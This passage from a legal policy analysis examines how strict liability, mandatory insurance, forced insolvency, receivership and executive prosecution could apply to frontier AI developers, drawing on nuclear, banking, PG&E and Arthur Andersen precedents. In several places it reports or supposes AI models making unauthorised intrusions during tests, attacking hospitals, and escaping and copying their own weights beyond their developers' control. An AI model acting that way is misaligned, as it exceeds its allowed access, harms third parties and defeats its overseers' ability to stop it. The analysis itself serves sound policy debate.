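In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, the independent researcher Trout (2024) proposes applying the nuclear model to frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable to third parties for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might refer to sums of money, particular technical failures, or damage to critical infrastructure. Liability would be capped and exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer. Every developer would have to buy insurance.

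Trout answers the objection that a cap on liability encourages carelessness by arguing that every company already has one, because it can't pay out more than it owns. If the law sets the cap well above a developer's assets and requires the developer to insure up to it, the developer bears more of the risk than it would with no cap and no insurance.

In the earlier example, a test had a one in a thousand chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and a developer with $40 billion had no financial reason to buy a $70 million safeguard. If the developer had to insure against harm of up to $200 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 million to cover the test. The developer would then save money by buying the safeguard, provided the safeguard removes the danger and the insurer can tell that it does.

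The result depends heavily on the size of the cap. Under the $16.3 billion limit that applies to American reactors, the same test would have an expected cost to the developer and its insurer of only $16.3 million, and the developer would skip the safeguard. A cap below a company's assets therefore weakens its incentive to be careful. This supports the critics of Price-Anderson, who call its limit an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds much to copy in nuclear law, but also points out that capping liability doesn't reduce the harm an accident can do. Victims or taxpayers bear the losses above the cap.

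Insurance could also correct for developers' optimism. Trout suggests that the most successful developers will tend to be those that most underestimate the danger, since they take risks that others avoid. A premium makes them pay now for a loss they don't expect. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers and press for safety rules, much as nuclear insurers do.

Trout also defends a cap by arguing, less convincingly, that raising it far above about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only make them develop less AI. But Gabriel Weil considers reducing the amount of a dangerous activity one of the main reasons to have strict liability. Whether the reduction is good or bad depends on how much good the extra AI development would do, and Trout assumes that it would do a lot.

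It is also unclear who would sell this much insurance. A $200 billion policy would be 400 times the largest private policy for an American nuclear site, and insurers have had almost 70 years to learn about reactors. Trout expects governments to help with risks that private insurers can't cover. If a government charged developers less than the risk warranted, that would be another form of subsidy.

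Kierans and colleagues would offer the liability cap as a reward to laboratories that document their safety work. They describe Price-Anderson as a model for encouraging companies to adopt safety standards voluntarily. The nuclear precedent doesn't really support this, because reactor owners must hold a licence, and the financial protection is a condition of it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

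Engineers can estimate how dangerous a reactor is, and regulators can measure the radiation that escapes. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5% probability of reactor core damage over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. There is no similar measure for AI. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised intrusions in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, but an insurer can infer almost nothing from this rate about the chance that a future model will kill people. Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear compared with those of nuclear accidents, but they think the growing literature on AI risks makes it easier to borrow nuclear safety methods.

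A lack of past accidents makes pricing difficult too. The average nuclear site pays about $1.5 million a year for its $500 million of private cover, or 0.3% of the maximum payout. Nobody knows whether 0.3% or 30% would be the right price for a frontier AI developer. Insurance may still be possible, because nuclear insurers also began with almost no accidents to learn from. The government backed them until November 1982, when the country licensed its 80th large reactor and the industry's own funds exceeded the original $560 million limit. AI insurance could also start with government backing.

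Nuclear reactors change slowly, which gives insurers time to learn. Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended in 2021 that Congress extend the Price-Anderson Act for only 10 years instead of the usual 20, mainly because new reactor designs were arriving, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress extended it by 40 years. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so an insurer would have little time to study one before it had to insure the next.

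The nuclear scheme also spreads the cost across 95 reactors. If six frontier developers had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion, about 16 times what one reactor owes. A shared fund works best when one member has an accident and the others go on earning money, but Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima. If a government suspended every similar model after a serious AI accident, the developers would lose their income just when they had to pay.

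Unlike a reactor, which stays in one place, a model can run as thousands of copies that all have the same flaw. If they fail in hospitals across the country on the same day, a law that limits liability per incident has to specify whether that is one incident or thousands. The question already matters for reactors, since the $47.8 billion limit for a Fukushima-like accident includes a separate second layer for each of the three reactors. Copies that escape might also go on doing harm after the developer has shut down its own computers, and unlike BP with its well, the developer might not know where they are.

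Nuclear accidents have their own scheme, so every other American property and liability policy excludes them, and it is usually obvious which claims are nuclear. An exclusion for AI would be much harder to apply because people use AI for almost everything. If a fire starts in a factory where AI agents control the machines, order the parts and schedule the repairs, the ordinary insurer and the AI insurer could argue for years about which should pay.

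## Could a company be made insolvent automatically?

BP and Union Carbide both stayed in business after their disasters, and no law required them to close. Insolvency depends on a company's finances rather than its conduct, so a legislature that wanted a frontier developer to fail after losing control of a system would have to write a new rule.

### Why an accident is not an insolvency

The U.S. Code's (2023) rules on debts to the federal government include both tests of insolvency, the balance-sheet test (whether debts exceed assets) and the cash-flow test (whether debts are paid as they fall due). Under those rules, a court presumes that a company is insolvent if it generally isn't paying its debts on time.

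A company can be insolvent under one test but not another. A developer with $40 billion of chips and data centres but only $200 million in the bank could fail to pay a $500 million judgment on time if nobody would lend it the other $300 million, even though it owns 80 times what it owes. A start-up with a large loan due in 2035 may owe more than it owns and still pay every bill for years.

An accident affects the result of either test only through the debts it creates, and those take time to become certain. The day after the attack in the hospital case, no court has ordered the developer to pay anything, so an accountant would have to estimate the claims and allow for the chance that they fail. If $60 billion in claims had an even chance of failing, the accountant might count them as $30 billion, and a developer with $40 billion would be solvent until it lost in court.

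A company does not enter insolvency proceedings automatically, even when it is clearly insolvent. In the United States, its directors usually decide whether to file. Creditors can also ask a court to force the company into bankruptcy, but generally not on the basis of claims that the company genuinely disputes. The company would genuinely dispute most claims after an AI accident.

### Four ways to write the rule

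The mildest version would leave damages uncapped and let them bankrupt the company. Victims sue, a court sets the sum, and the developer may keep running its models through years of appeals. This bankrupts the company only if the harm exceeds its assets, which it doesn't in the hospital case. Adding punitive damages would probably not be enough. They normally require proof of bad conduct, and in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, the developer would owe $5 billion in total, an eighth of its assets.

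A legislature could instead make any developer that lost control of a system owe the government 110% of its assets, a debt it could not pay. The debt would arise on the day of the official finding, but someone would still have to value the company and ask a court to open insolvency proceedings. In the hospital case, the developer has $40 billion in assets, so it would owe the government $44 billion on top of the $500 million it owed the victims. If the two debts ranked equally, each creditor would receive about 90 cents on the dollar, and a rule meant to punish the developer would cost the victims about $50 million.

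American law avoids this result in a liquidation, where penalties that don't compensate anyone rank behind ordinary debts. The victims would then get their $500 million, and the government would get the remaining $39.5 billion. The size of the debt hardly matters then, because the government is confiscating the shareholders' stake. A statute could provide for that more plainly.

A state's attorney general can ask a judge to dissolve a company by revoking its charter, but judges rarely do so unless the company's crimes are severe and continual, according to H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a legal teaching text. In 1912, Tennessee's highest court restored the charter of a Nashville baseball club that had lost it for playing on Sundays. An Illinois medical school that sold degrees for $25 lost its charter in 1899, although the court never found that it had committed a crime.

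Delaware's law matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated there. In November 2018, the state's attorney general asked a court to cancel the registration of four companies linked to Backpage, a website notorious for sex trafficking. Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019) describes this as the first use of a new power over limited liability companies. The four companies agreed to a judgment in June 2019. By then, Backpage had pleaded guilty, closed its website and agreed to forfeit its assets to the federal government. The cancellation would still take effect only 31 days after the criminal case ended, because federal prosecutors wanted the companies to exist until the court had dealt with the charges and other people's claims.

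The corporate death penalty therefore came after criminal law had dismantled the business. Backpage offers little guidance on how a judge would close a working company with thousands of staff and millions of customers. Delaware's test also requires abuse or misuse of a company's powers, which implies misconduct, so a careful developer would probably keep its charter.

The closest thing to an automatic rule is the American system for failing banks, described in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022) by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or explain in writing why something else would work better. Tangible equity is roughly what shareholders would have left if the bank sold its physical and financial assets and paid its debts. Any alternative to a receiver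 needs the FDIC's agreement and lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator renews it. If the bank's equity is still that low on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first reached 2%, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank is solvent, improving in several listed ways and, in the written opinion of two agency heads, not expected to fail.

Milder measures start earlier. A bank that is short of capital has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring it, and the FDIC can order a bank in worse condition to dismiss its executives, even if they did it no harm. That is a personal penalty without fault, but the penalty is losing a job. (In Britain, a senior manager whose reckless decision makes a bank fail can go to prison.)

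The FDIC normally looks for a buyer in secret, takes sealed bids and completes the process within 90 days, according to its *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*. As receiver it can transfer the bank's assets without the consent of a court or anyone else. For large banks, it now plans mainly to sell the bank over a weekend or run it for a short time itself, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026). If one of the very largest banks failed, shareholders and unsecured creditors would bear most of the losses, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024).

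| | Uncapped damages | Debt above assets | Dissolution | Bank-style receivership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Victims, then a court | An official, then a court | Attorney general, then a judge | The regulator |
| How fast | Years | The debt arises at once; proceedings take longer | Seven months for Backpage, which consented | About 90 days, or a weekend in a crisis |
| Shareholders | Lose everything only if the harm exceeds the assets | Lose everything | Keep any surplus | Usually lose everything |
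| Lenders | Secured lenders come first; others share with victims | Secured lenders come first; others may compete with the government | Recover before shareholders | Secured lenders come first; others wait behind depositors |
| Staff | Stay while there is money | Probably start leaving at once | Stay only to wind up the business | Work for the receiver or a buyer |
| Victims | Wait for judgment, then share what is left | Get full payment only if they rank high enough | Recover before shareholders | Depend on the order of payment in the statute |

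Receivership is the most practical of these, but it works partly because regulators can read a bank's capital from accounts it already has to file. A version for AI could require each developer to hold capital in proportion to the harm its models might do, and put any developer with too little capital into receivership. An accident would then count through the resulting claims, which would reduce the developer's capital. The developer in the hospital case would probably avoid receivership, because $500 million is a small part of what it owns.

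### A utility that went bankrupt and pleaded guilty

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies about 16 million people in California, is the closest real example of the whole proposal. In November 2018 a worn-out hook on one of its transmission towers failed and started the Camp Fire, which nearly wiped out the town of Paradise. According to KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire*, a grand jury found that the company had ignored repeated warnings. In 2007 an engineer asked for $800,000 to replace part of the line. Managers allocated $200,000, and the company scrapped the work two years later.

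California already had a form of strict liability for such fires. Its constitution requires compensation when private property is damaged for public use, and state courts apply this to private utilities under a doctrine called inverse condemnation. Owners must prove that the utility's equipment caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The bankruptcy judge rejected PG&E's challenge to the doctrine in *Memorandum Decision on Inverse Condemnation* (Montali, 2019). The doctrine covers only property, so the families of the dead had to rely on other law.

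PG&E chose to file for bankruptcy on 29 January 2019, less than three months after the fire, with an estimated $30 billion of liabilities from the fires of 2017 and 2018. An appeals judge later called it "a solvent bankrupt", because its assets exceeded its known liabilities by nearly $20 billion when it filed (Lucero, in *In re PG&E Corp*). The fire claims could have exceeded that surplus, so nobody could be sure on the day of filing whether the fires had made PG&E insolvent.

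In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. It agreed to a fine of at most $3.5 million, about $42,000 for each death. Prosecutors considered charging individuals but decided they lacked the evidence. PG&E had admitted that it failed to maintain its equipment (Los Angeles Times, *PG&E pleads guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter over Paradise fire*, 2020), so the convictions did not rest on strict liability.

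PG&E's bankruptcy plan set aside $25.5 billion for the fires, including $13.5 billion for about 70,000 families and businesses. These victims got half of their money in PG&E shares, while insurers and public agencies got only cash. Insurance Journal reported that bondholders had offered a rival plan that would have wiped out the existing stock's value. More than 85% of the victims who voted backed the company's plan, according to Los Angeles Times' *PG&E fire victims approve power giant’s bankruptcy plan* (2020). Three members of the victims' committee resigned in protest at the use of shares. PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020, put 22.19% of its stock into a trust for the victims, and kept supplying power (CBS News' *PG&E Exits Bankruptcy, Pays $5 Billion Into Wildfire Fund*).

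The Fire Victim Trust made its last payment in October 2026, nearly eight years after the Camp Fire. Victims have received 71.25% of what it awarded them, or $13.96 billion out of $19.57 billion (Fire Victim Trust, 2026). "In bankruptcy, no one gets 100%," its trustee, Cathy Yanni, said in a report summarised in ABI's *PG&E Fire Victims Will Soon Receive Final Compensation*. But under PG&E's bankruptcy plan, a group of its trade creditors was due its full principal plus interest, according to Mondaq's *Recent Ninth Circuit Decision Regarding Interest on Claims*. The victims did worse because they had accepted a fixed fund before anyone knew how much their claims were worth.

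Californians are still arguing about who should bear such losses. In August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom dropped a plan to ease utilities' wildfire costs after lawmakers, insurers and survivors objected (Kuang and Sumagaysay, *After weeks of pushback, Newsom drops his utility wildfire cost plan*, 2026). A month later he signed a law that gives regulators until 2028 to recommend how utilities could cover the victims' shortfall (FireRescue1, *Calif. governor signs bill ordering study on compensating PG&E wildfire victims*, 2026).

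PG&E's victims needed the company to survive, even though its survival was unpopular. Half of their fund was in PG&E shares, which might have been worthless if a judge had closed the company in 2020.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen collapsed after it was prosecuted, although no rule made it insolvent automatically. One of the world's five largest accounting firms, it audited Enron, the energy company that failed in 2001. Andersen's staff shredded documents about Enron as investigators closed in. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. The sentence was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, which a firm with about 85,000 staff could easily have survived. But clients had started leaving before the trial, and federal rules barred convicted firms from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up that work in August.

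In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong. By then the firm had only about 200 employees left.

The severe rule requires no guilty mind, so that mistake could not happen under it, but others could. Investigators might learn from the developer's logs, a year later, that a thief and not the model had attacked the hospital. A legislature could reduce the danger by separating the urgent steps from the permanent ones. A temporary manager would take over and stop the model at once, but nobody could sell or close the company until an appeal court had reviewed the finding, which it would have to do within perhaps six months. Some clients and staff would leave anyway, as Andersen's did before the verdict.

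### What would happen inside a failed AI developer?

Victims might recover little because secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, are paid from those assets first. Suppose the hypothetical developer, which has $40 billion in assets, has borrowed $30 billion against its chips and data centres and causes $20 billion of harm. The lenders take $30 billion, and the victims get at most half of what they are owed. If the law put victims first, they would recover everything and the lenders would lose $10 billion. Several American states already have a similar rule for polluted land, under which the state's claim for clean-up costs can rank ahead of a mortgage. Lenders would charge AI companies more, and might start asking about safety before they lend. It would be fairer to apply the rule only to new loans.

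Suppliers would also compete with victims for the company's assets. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. An insolvent company can usually abandon such contracts, but its suppliers can then claim for their losses. If the developer in the original hospital case had commitments of that size and no secured loans, and its suppliers lost a tenth of the total, it would face $90 billion of claims with $40 billion of assets. The hospitals and families would receive about $222 million of the $500 million they were owed, which the developer could have paid in full if the law had left it in business.

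Priority for victims would fix that, but it would not stop the failure from spreading. Suppliers may have borrowed heavily to build data centres for the developer, and their lenders would lose money too. The FDIC deals with a similar problem by setting up a bridge bank, a temporary institution that takes over a failed bank's business. A bridge company for AI could keep paying suppliers and serving hospitals or power companies while it retired the dangerous model. But much of the developer would survive under another name, so this would fall short of a corporate death penalty.

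The model's weights are a harder problem, because they may be the most valuable thing the developer owns. A bankruptcy trustee must raise money for creditors, and the highest bidder might be a rival with worse safety practices. In *Midlantic National Bank v New Jersey* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped a trustee from breaching safety laws by abandoning a site contaminated with toxic oil. That ruling offers some protection, but selling the weights to a careless buyer is different from abandoning them.

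One fix is state custody, in which an agency would take control of the weights as soon as the trigger was met, and nobody could sell, copy or run them without its approval. This works only if the agency finds every copy, including any the model has made. Custody would also give the government a powerful hacking tool that it might be tempted to use.

A receiver could lose staff faster than any other asset. Most of the people who know how to find and stop an escaped model work for the company that built it, and if their shares became worthless overnight, competitors could hire them within days. The rule for failed financial companies in FDIC (2011) already covers work that employees do for the receiver, and lets the receiver recover pay from senior executives. An AI law could guarantee containment staff wages and retention bonuses ahead of every other debt, and require developers to set aside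 money in advance for the computing that an investigation needs. The criminal part of the severe rule adds to the receiver's problems, because executives who expect to stand trial have good reason not to answer questions.

Finally, the rule would affect companies unequally. OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly AI companies and could be destroyed by it, whereas Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. If Alphabet put its riskiest tests into a subsidiary with $50 million, the trigger would bankrupt only the subsidiary. Under *United States v Bestfoods* (1998), an American parent company isn't liable for a subsidiary's pollution just because it owns the subsidiary.

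Under banking law, the FDIC can't accept an undercapitalised bank's recovery plan unless every company that controls the bank guarantees that the bank will comply with it. An AI law could similarly require parent companies to guarantee their laboratories' debts before training starts. However, the banking statute limits the guarantee to 5% of the bank's assets, so it's a precedent for making a parent contribute, but not for making it insolvent. An unlimited guarantee would ensure that victims were paid. But if it made Alphabet insolvent, the company's search engine, maps and phone software would also be closed or sold because of a mistake in one laboratory, and it is hard to imagine a government going through with that.

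### Constitutional limits

The American constitution would allow some versions of forced insolvency but probably not the bluntest ones, because the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare, because forfeiting it all would have been grossly disproportionate to the offence. In the hospital case, a $44 billion debt to the government would be 88 times the harm, and the developer had followed standard practice. The amendment's ban on excessive fines doesn't limit damages that one private party pays another, so it would not prevent uncapped compensation. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the ban protects companies, though Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does.

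Due process requires a fair chance to contest the finding, but banks get less warning than most businesses. In *Fahey v Mallonee* (1947) the Supreme Court let regulators seize a savings and loan association before any hearing, partly because a public investigation could destroy the association. An escaped AI model would be at least as urgent. This reasoning supports taking control of the company first and holding the hearing soon afterwards, but not a liquidation that no court can review.

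The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. According to JD Supra, PG&E argued that no-fault liability violated this requirement if the company couldn't pass the cost on to its customers. A property lawyer quoted in *To Hold Us Liable for a Taking Would Be a Taking* (2019) thought PG&E was unlikely to win, and Montali rejected the argument. Strict liability is therefore probably safe from this objection.

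State custody of weights is more exposed to takings claims, because officials would be seizing valuable property. In *Horne v Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay growers for raisins it took from them. A legislature might avoid the problem by making custody a condition of a licence to train frontier models. Federal courts have rejected takings claims from the owners of seized banks, reasoning that the owners knew about the regulators' powers when they went into banking.

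Under a proposal from September 2026, a legislature would declare a particular company an "unlimited liability corporation" because of its past misconduct, for example after its AI had killed a million people. Anyone suing the company could then also pursue the personal assets of its chief executive and other decision makers. The proposal was meant mainly to make AI executives consider what angry survivors might do to them, not to serve as a draft law. The main objection, raised by one critic, was that such a law would be a bill of attainder, which punishes a named person or group without a trial. The US Constitution forbids both Congress and the states to pass one.

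The objection is strong, and a case from the nuclear industry supports it. After a steam generator leaked at Consolidated Edison's Indian Point plant in 2000, New York passed a law that barred that company alone from charging customers for the costs of the shutdown. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2002 as a bill of attainder, and held that the constitutional ban on such bills protects companies as well as people.

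A general law could avoid the problem by requiring every company that trains models above a certain size to accept unlimited liability from a future date. Britain and parts of Canada already allow unlimited companies. Until the 1930s, shareholders in a failed American national bank could lose their investment and then owe the same amount again. If the liability fell on shareholders, though, wealthy investors would probably sell before the law took effect, and the most willing buyers would be people with few other assets.

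## Can executives be punished for an accident they did not intend?

Forced insolvency mainly hurts shareholders, so the severe rule adds prosecution of executives. For most serious crimes, though, a prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind, which an executive whose company had an accident may not have had. American law makes an exception for some regulatory offences, and a few executives have served prison sentences of several months under it.

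### Why prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty mind

In 1948 Joseph Morissette, a scrap dealer in Michigan, took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings from an Air Force range, flattened them and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge told the jury that this belief was no defence, and the jury convicted him of stealing government property. In *Morissette v United States* (1952) the Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson explained that criminal blame depends on a person choosing wrong over right, which someone who makes an honest mistake has not done.

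Jackson accepted that some offences do not require criminal intent. As factories, cars and packaged food spread, legislatures began to punish people who sold impure food or broke safety rules, whether or not they knew about the problem. He noted that these "public welfare offenses" usually carried small penalties and did little damage to a person's reputation.

The size of the penalty became more important in *Staples v United States* (1994). Federal agents had found a rifle in Harold Staples's home that someone had altered to fire automatically. Owning an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove Staples knew the rifle could fire automatically, partly because Congress was unlikely to have intended so harsh a sentence for someone who didn't know.

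Both cases are about what Congress meant, and Congress can drop the mental element if it does so clearly. The constitutional limits on this are less settled. In 1985 a federal appeals court rejected a felony charge against a man who had sold a necklace made of hawk and owl talons, because a sentence of up to two years without proof of a guilty mind violated due process. Another appeals court disagreed the next year. An American statute that imprisoned AI executives for many years without proof of fault would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge. In Canada, the Supreme Court held in 1985 that a law can't combine absolute liability with prison.

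### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

The exception that matters most to executives comes from food and drug law. Joseph Dotterweich managed a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of the drugs did not match their labels. A jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company, and in *United States v Dotterweich* (1943) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the shipments. His "responsible share" in them was enough. He got a fine and 60 days' probation. Justice Felix Frankfurter admitted that the rule could be harsh, but thought Congress preferred to put the burden on people who could at least find out about a danger than on customers who could not.

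John Park was much further from the problem, running Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, from Philadelphia. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. Park asked his staff about the letter, learned that a vice president was dealing with the problem, and did nothing more. A second inspection found more signs of rats. Park was convicted on five counts and fined $50 for each, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *United States v Park* (1975).

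Under these cases, a prosecution goes through four steps:

1. The company broke a law that requires no guilty mind.
2. The defendant's position gave them the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly.
3. The defendant failed to do so.
4. If the defendant offers evidence of having been powerless to prevent the violation, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that this is untrue.

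For the last step, *Park* requires the officer only to produce some evidence. The burden of proof stays with the government, although Slabe describes the step as a defence that the officer has to show.

The sentences became heavier in *United States v DeCoster* (2016). Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and the government accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. Each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed, arguing that prison was unconstitutional for an offence without a guilty mind, and lost by two votes to one.

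The case supports strict criminal liability less than it first appears to. The trial judge found that the DeCosters knew or should have known about the risks on their farms, and one of the two judges who upheld the sentences did so because the men had been negligent. Park also had a warning, since inspectors had found a similar problem in another Acme warehouse. Neither case shows that a court would imprison an executive who had been careful.

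The maximum sentence for a first offence of this kind is one year in prison, but other consequences may be more severe. Three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty under the doctrine in 2007 and received probation. A federal agency then excluded them from government health programmes for 12 years, although an appeals court later told it to justify the length.

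Prosecutors can't simply apply the doctrine to the intrusions of summer 2026. It makes officers liable for offences that require no guilty mind, but American hacking law requires intent. Congress would first have to create a suitable offence, such as running a dangerous test without a specified form of containment.

### Three British models

Britain has tried three other ways of punishing businesses and their managers for serious failures. One is the failure-to-prevent offence, which Parliament introduced for bribery in 2010 and later extended to tax evasion and fraud. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation avoids conviction if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud,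 or that it was reasonable to have none. The penalty is an unlimited fine, and the offence doesn't apply to individual managers.

The defence can fail even when a firm reports the bribery itself. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, discovered that its managing director had arranged bribes and reported them to the police. It argued at trial that a business of its size didn't need elaborate rules, but in 2018 a jury decided that its procedures were inadequate. The firm had stopped trading and had no money, so the judge imposed no penalty.

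Corporate manslaughter requires more fault. Under a 2007 Act, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected, provided that senior management played a substantial part in the failure. Cotswold Geotechnical was the first company convicted, after a trench collapse killed a young geologist. Its £385,000 fine was more than a year's turnover. The trial judge accepted that the fine might put the company into liquidation and called this unfortunate but unavoidable. The Court of Appeal upheld the fine in 2011. British courts can therefore impose a criminal fine that puts a company out of business, but only after proof of a gross failure. Prosecutors can't charge individuals under the Act and must instead charge them with gross negligence manslaughter.

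The third model, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, applies to senior bankers. Under section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, a senior manager commits a crime by taking a decision that makes a bank fail, or by not trying to stop such a decision. The manager must have known that the decision might cause failure, and their conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. The maximum sentence is seven years.

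There have been no known prosecutions under section 36 since it came into force in March 2016. This is little evidence of whether it deters bankers, because few British banks have failed since then, and it would be difficult to prove that one decision brought down a bank. A similar offence for AI might be easier to prosecute, because a single decision to start or continue a test can lead directly to an escape, and the company would have a record of who made it.

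### What the AI proposals would punish

**The AI Agent Accountability Act.** Senators Hawley and Murphy announced this bill to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act on 1 October 2026. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the most detailed account. An operator, the person or company running an agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

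"Should have known" is a negligence standard. Shortly before the announcement, Hawley had described a recklessness standard, which is harder for prosecutors to prove because it requires awareness of the risk. He said the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

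It would often be easy to prove that a frontier developer knew of the risk. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to. A trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

葉 reports that Murphy has said executives could go to jail. It is less clear how liability would pass from the company to a particular executive. The bill would also let state attorneys general prosecute, which would matter if the federal Justice Department were unwilling to.

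Slabe's proposed offence adapts section 199 to AI. The prosecution would have to prove only that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system and that the system caused enough harm. Deployment includes internal use, so the offence would clearly cover an unreleased research model, which product liability law might not.

The company avoids conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Prosecutors do not have to show that the AI intended anything or that its behaviour matched the definition of an existing crime. Slabe expects few convictions and a public trial that becomes "a trial of the safeguards". The main purpose is to change how companies treat risk.

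As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences, under which an officer can go to prison for up to 25 years if negligence causes a death at work. The proposed AI offence has no equivalent for individuals.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to prosecute companies whose AI systems contribute to crimes. His office opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 after reading the chat logs of Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

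The proposal of 8 September would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including one with practical control over its training or safety settings. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists suspension from doing business in the state among the penalties. But The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) points out that Uthmeier's office released no full text and did not specify what a company would have to know or intend. Without that detail, it's impossible to tell yet whether the offence would be strict.

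Uthmeier conceded that "you can't lock up a company behind bars" and said his office was also examining how much executives knew and how involved they were, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). This suggests that any case against a person would still depend on fault.

The UK superintelligence bill, which Alex Sobel introduced in September, is the most severe of the four and would apply even if no harm had occurred. Under ControlAI's draft, a person would commit an offence by intentionally trying to develop a superintelligent system, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. Individuals could be imprisoned for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would have to confiscate the model's weights and normally destroy them.

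The offence of working to facilitate superintelligence also covers work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, such as breaking into computers without meaningful human direction. A security firm could commit it by training a model to find weaknesses in its customers' networks, even if the firm had no interest in superintelligence. A separate offence, also carrying up to life in prison, covers deliberate work to automate AI research. According to 葉, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told a Senate hearing that AI companies are already competing to do this.

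The bill also defines "reckless disregard" more broadly than usual. It includes failing to give the risk due consideration where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have. That covers someone who never thought about the risk, which would normally be negligence. If the company's work has materially improved a precursor skill, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk. Breaking the official safety rules is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

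Anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for a company's offence is treated as having committed it too. An individual has a defence only if they can show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who took every precaution but knew what the project was for would not have this defence.

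The bill is more lenient towards people who report their own accidents, provided they had taken the required precautions. The home secretary would have to set up a scheme so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter them from reporting. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government has said the bill is not the right approach.

### Which offences are strict?

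The table compares the AI proposals with two existing laws and with the severe rule.

| Offence | Act | Mental state | Defence | Who is charged | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer doctrine (US food and drug law) | Not preventing or correcting a violation | None | Powerlessness | Officers with authority over the problem | One year in prison for a first offence |
| Section 36 (UK banks) | A decision that makes a bank fail | Awareness of the risk, and conduct far below the expected standard | No special defence | Senior managers | Seven years |
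| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Running an agent that hacks | Knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss | Unclear | Operators | Prison, according to Murphy; length unclear |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking | Knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Unclear | Developers and, according to Murphy, their executives | Prison, according to Murphy; length unclear |
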